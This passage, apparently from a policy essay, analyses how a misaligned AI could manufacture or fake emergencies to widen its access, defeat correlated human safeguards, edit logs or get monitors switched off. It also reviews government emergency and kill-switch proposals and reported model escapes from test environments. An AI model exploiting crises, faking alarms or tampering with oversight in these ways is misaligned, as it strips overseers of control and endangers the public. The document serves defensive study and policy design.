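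Yudkowsky's argument doesn't require opportunity to depend on capability, since the gap exists whether an AI finds its opening or makes it. Clymer's reply can still hold if opportunity depends moderately on capability. An AI that occasionally gains an extra login through a false alarm is also taking small steps, which developers may notice and correct. The reply is seriously weakened if a system that developers still consider safe to experiment on can turn narrow access into very broad access within days.

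### One crisis, several safeguards

One objection to Yudkowsky's arithmetic is that if two thirds of the safety methods still work, one of them may be enough to prevent a disaster. This holds only if the methods don't all fail under the same conditions. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) gives the example of ten safeguards that each have a one in ten chance of failing. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one in ten if the safeguards always fail together, in which case nine of them add no protection.

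Dung and Mai checked seven AI safety techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. Three techniques that are easy to adopt (training on human feedback, on AI feedback, and under a weaker supervisor) shared almost all their weaknesses. Six of the seven techniques could fail if an AI learned to behave well in training but not in unfamiliar situations, and a national emergency would be very unfamiliar. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it leaves out monitoring and governance, where a crisis would probably do the most damage.

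Suppose the ministry has three such safeguards: an analyst reads the logs, a manager approves new servers, and an outside auditor reviews both. In an ordinary week, each misses a problem 10% of the time, so all three miss it 0.1% of the time. In a crisis week, each misses it 80% of the time, so all three miss it 51% of the time.

If one week in fifty is a crisis week, each of the three safeguards fails 11.4% of the time on average. Multiplying those averages gives a chance of about one in 675 that all three miss an attempt. For attempts at random times, the actual chance is about one in 89, because most joint failures happen in crisis weeks. An AI that creates a crisis and then acts has a 51% chance of getting past all three.

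The gap between 675 and 89 can arise without any influence from the AI, since a criminal gang can distract all three people just as well. The AI's ability to make openings affects only the last number, because it lets the AI choose the week.

Dung and Mai recommend prioritizing techniques that fail under different conditions from the rest, even if they are less reliable on their own. A fourth official as distractible as the others would cut the 51% to 41%. A spending cap that the cloud company enforces automatically, and that fails 20% of the time in any week, would cut it to 10%, although the official would be the better safeguard in an ordinary week.

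### Limits on capability and limits on access

A developer can limit capability, for instance by refusing to release a model that is too good at breaking into computers. Whoever deploys a model can limit its access and permissions. Stix and colleagues advise this because nobody yet knows which capabilities are dangerous.

Manufactured openings complicate this advice. An emergency can get the ministry's existing model more access within an hour, so a limit on access is only as strong as the rules for changing it under pressure. Limits on capability should hold better, since an emergency can't make that model more capable, although somebody might rush a stronger one into service. But to prevent manufactured crises, capability limits would have to cover the skills needed to create one, and researchers have mostly tested those skills separately.

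The ministry could connect the two kinds of limit by letting any manager widen a weak system's access, but requiring approval from two people outside the affected department for a more capable system. This is worth doing even if no AI ever creates a crisis, because an AI could take advantage of a hurried manager just as easily in a crisis it didn't cause.

### Rules for the emergency itself

People make better rules for an emergency before it starts. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, recommends that governments prepare for an AI crisis with emergency powers that take effect automatically when defined conditions are met. These powers would let officials quickly demand data and restrict AI operations, within limits that judges could enforce.

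An AI that knows the conditions for an automatic trigger can try to fake them. The danger depends on what the trigger does. The ministry's AI has a reason to raise a false alarm if an alarm suspends the approval rule for new servers, but much less reason if it freezes the AI's permissions at their current level. Even a trigger that tightens control isn't completely safe, because an AI could fake an incident to get a rival or its own monitoring system switched off.

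Somebody should confirm an alarm through a channel the AI can't alter, such as by phoning a hospital or inspecting the server directly. Asking a second copy of the same model would be a poor check because it might make the same mistake or cooperate with the first. Such cooperation is one of the seven conditions in Dung and Mai's comparison.

The ministry also needs a rule about what it may do before anybody has confirmed the alarm. It could lock accounts and disconnect machines on the AI's report alone, since those steps can be reversed and don't give the AI more power. It shouldn't expand the AI's authority based on evidence the AI supplied. Any extra rights it does grant should expire on a fixed date.

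After the crisis, investigators should find out how it started, even if the answer seems obvious. They can do this only if the logs are intact, and an AI with administrator rights may be able to edit them. The ministry could therefore copy the logs to another organisation as they are written.

These rules are worth the effort only if openings depend at least a little on what the AI does. If no AI could ever fake or provoke an emergency, independent confirmation would still catch honest errors, but a separate inquiry into the AI's role in every crisis would be mostly wasted.

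### What governments have done so far

Governments have started to prepare for AI emergencies, but most of the stronger powers are still proposals.

- **China.** The Strategist, an Australian security policy site, reports that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks. National guidelines set severity levels and a four-phase response.
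- **California.** Under a law that the Governor of California (2025) signed, companies and the public can report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announces recommendations that would also let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
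- **United States.** The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Congress hasn't passed, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system after certain incidents. A second group of lawmakers has outlined a bill with "targeted emergency authority" over dangerous models, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).
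- **United Kingdom.** Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reports that members of the House of Lords want similar shutdown powers. Burges Salmon's *Preparing for AI emergencies* summarises a proposal from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, to let ministers demand information from AI companies, direct what they do and restrict access to their models.

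A duty to report incidents helps investigators more than it helps people who have to respond the same day. The Future Society's *AI Security Policy* says California, New York and the European Union now require incident reports, but warns that "reporting is not response". The American bill would give companies up to 15 days to report an incident, and a fabricated crisis could be over by then.

The bill is the most detailed of these proposals, and several of its provisions suit a manufactured crisis quite well. It covers an AI that conceals its actions from a monitoring system or interferes with a shutdown, even if nobody has been hurt. The Secretary's orders must be proportionate, and could be as mild as suspending one account. A company that received an order would have to preserve the model and its records.

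Other provisions of the bill fit a manufactured crisis less well. The Secretary could act only after determining that one of the listed incidents had occurred, and all of them involve misbehaviour by an AI. If a false flag succeeded, officials would blame somebody else and have no grounds to use the power. The forensic review that the bill requires would check whether the company obeyed the order. The Secretary could also investigate where the crisis came from, but wouldn't have to.

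The bill excludes anything that happens during structured testing. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked a technology start-up. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* points out that another event like this probably wouldn't trigger the bill's new power. The four Anthropic break-ins also happened during exercises, so the same doubt would apply to them.

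A manufactured crisis could make it even harder to shut down an escaped AI by occupying the engineers and judges needed to do it. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could now cut an escaped AI's electricity both quickly and legally. Officials might not know where it was running, and cutting grid power might not stop it, since data centres that lost their grid connection in two recent events kept running on their own backup power. Colgan and colleagues add that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to do it.

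### What the precautions cost

Confirming an alarm takes time, and most alarms that reach this stage may be real. Suppose confirmation takes an hour, and each hour of delay in responding to a genuine attack costs the ministry £20,000. Over ten genuine attacks, the rule costs £200,000. That is worth spending to prevent one serious manufactured crisis, but it is wasted if nobody ever attempts one. In an epidemic, people might die during the delay. The ministry can limit the harm from waiting by immediately starting work that gives the AI no new authority, such as restoring backups by hand.

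Fast restrictions can also cut off more users than intended. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models. Anthropic couldn't check customers' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everybody. Access returned on 1 July, according to Tom's Hardware. A hospital that depended on a model for urgent work could hardly wait that long, so emergency plans need to include a substitute. The American bill suggests a backup system or an earlier version of the same AI.

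Another harm is unfounded suspicion. Suppose one crisis in 100 is manufactured, and investigators reach the right answer 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 crises, they will identify nine of the ten manufactured ones but wrongly label 99 of the 990 genuine ones as manufactured, so only about one accusation in twelve will be true. Chatham House describes how competing accounts of the origin of COVID-19 fed political division and conspiracy theories, which made it harder to prepare for the next pandemic. It recommends that countries share intelligence and investigate jointly, though it doubts that any finding will convince everyone.

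False alarms about AI carry a similar risk. Stix and colleagues worry that without a clear definition of loss of control, people will "cry wolf" over lesser incidents and others will stop believing in the threat. Routinely investigating every major crisis might help, because opening an inquiry would then imply nothing about the cause.

A head of state might also stage an AI incident to justify using emergency powers to take control of a company's models, much as Yoon tried to create a reason for martial law. Under the American bill, a company would have 48 hours to ask the official who issued the order to reconsider it, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Quick judicial review would be very important if the incident were staged, even though it would slow the response to a real one.

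### Crises also tighten the rules

Events in 2026 suggest how an AI that manufactures a crisis may end up with less freedom than before. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) describes lawmakers calling for a shutdown power within days of the OpenAI model's break-in. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups told Senate leaders that the summer's incidents justified binding federal standards. California's November announcement also cited dozens of cases where AI models had escaped test environments.

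None of these incidents was a manufactured crisis, and most of the responses are still recommendations or bills, but they are reasonable evidence that early failures can reduce risk. A misaligned AI that understood this pattern would have another reason to avoid clumsy attempts. It would then stay harmless for longer, but people would not get the warning that a failed attempt provides.

Chatham House finds that crises seldom produce new kinds of governance and more often bring existing plans into force. For example, diplomats had drafted an amendment to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of gases used in refrigeration, years before governments agreed to it in 2016. The American bill may be a small example of the same pattern, since its text is dated 13 July, at least a week before the news that brought it attention.

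Chatham House therefore advises governments to draft agreements now, while they have time to negotiate. These agreements should fix the core obligations in advance and include separate parts that officials can adapt to the crisis. The case for preparing this way does not depend on a link between capability and opportunity, since the agreements would be just as useful after an accident.

A manufactured crisis may also lead people to choose the wrong plan. After the break-in in July, everybody knew that an AI was responsible, so lawmakers turned to rules about AI. If an AI staged an attack and the public blamed a foreign power, governments might adopt an existing plan to deploy military AI faster.
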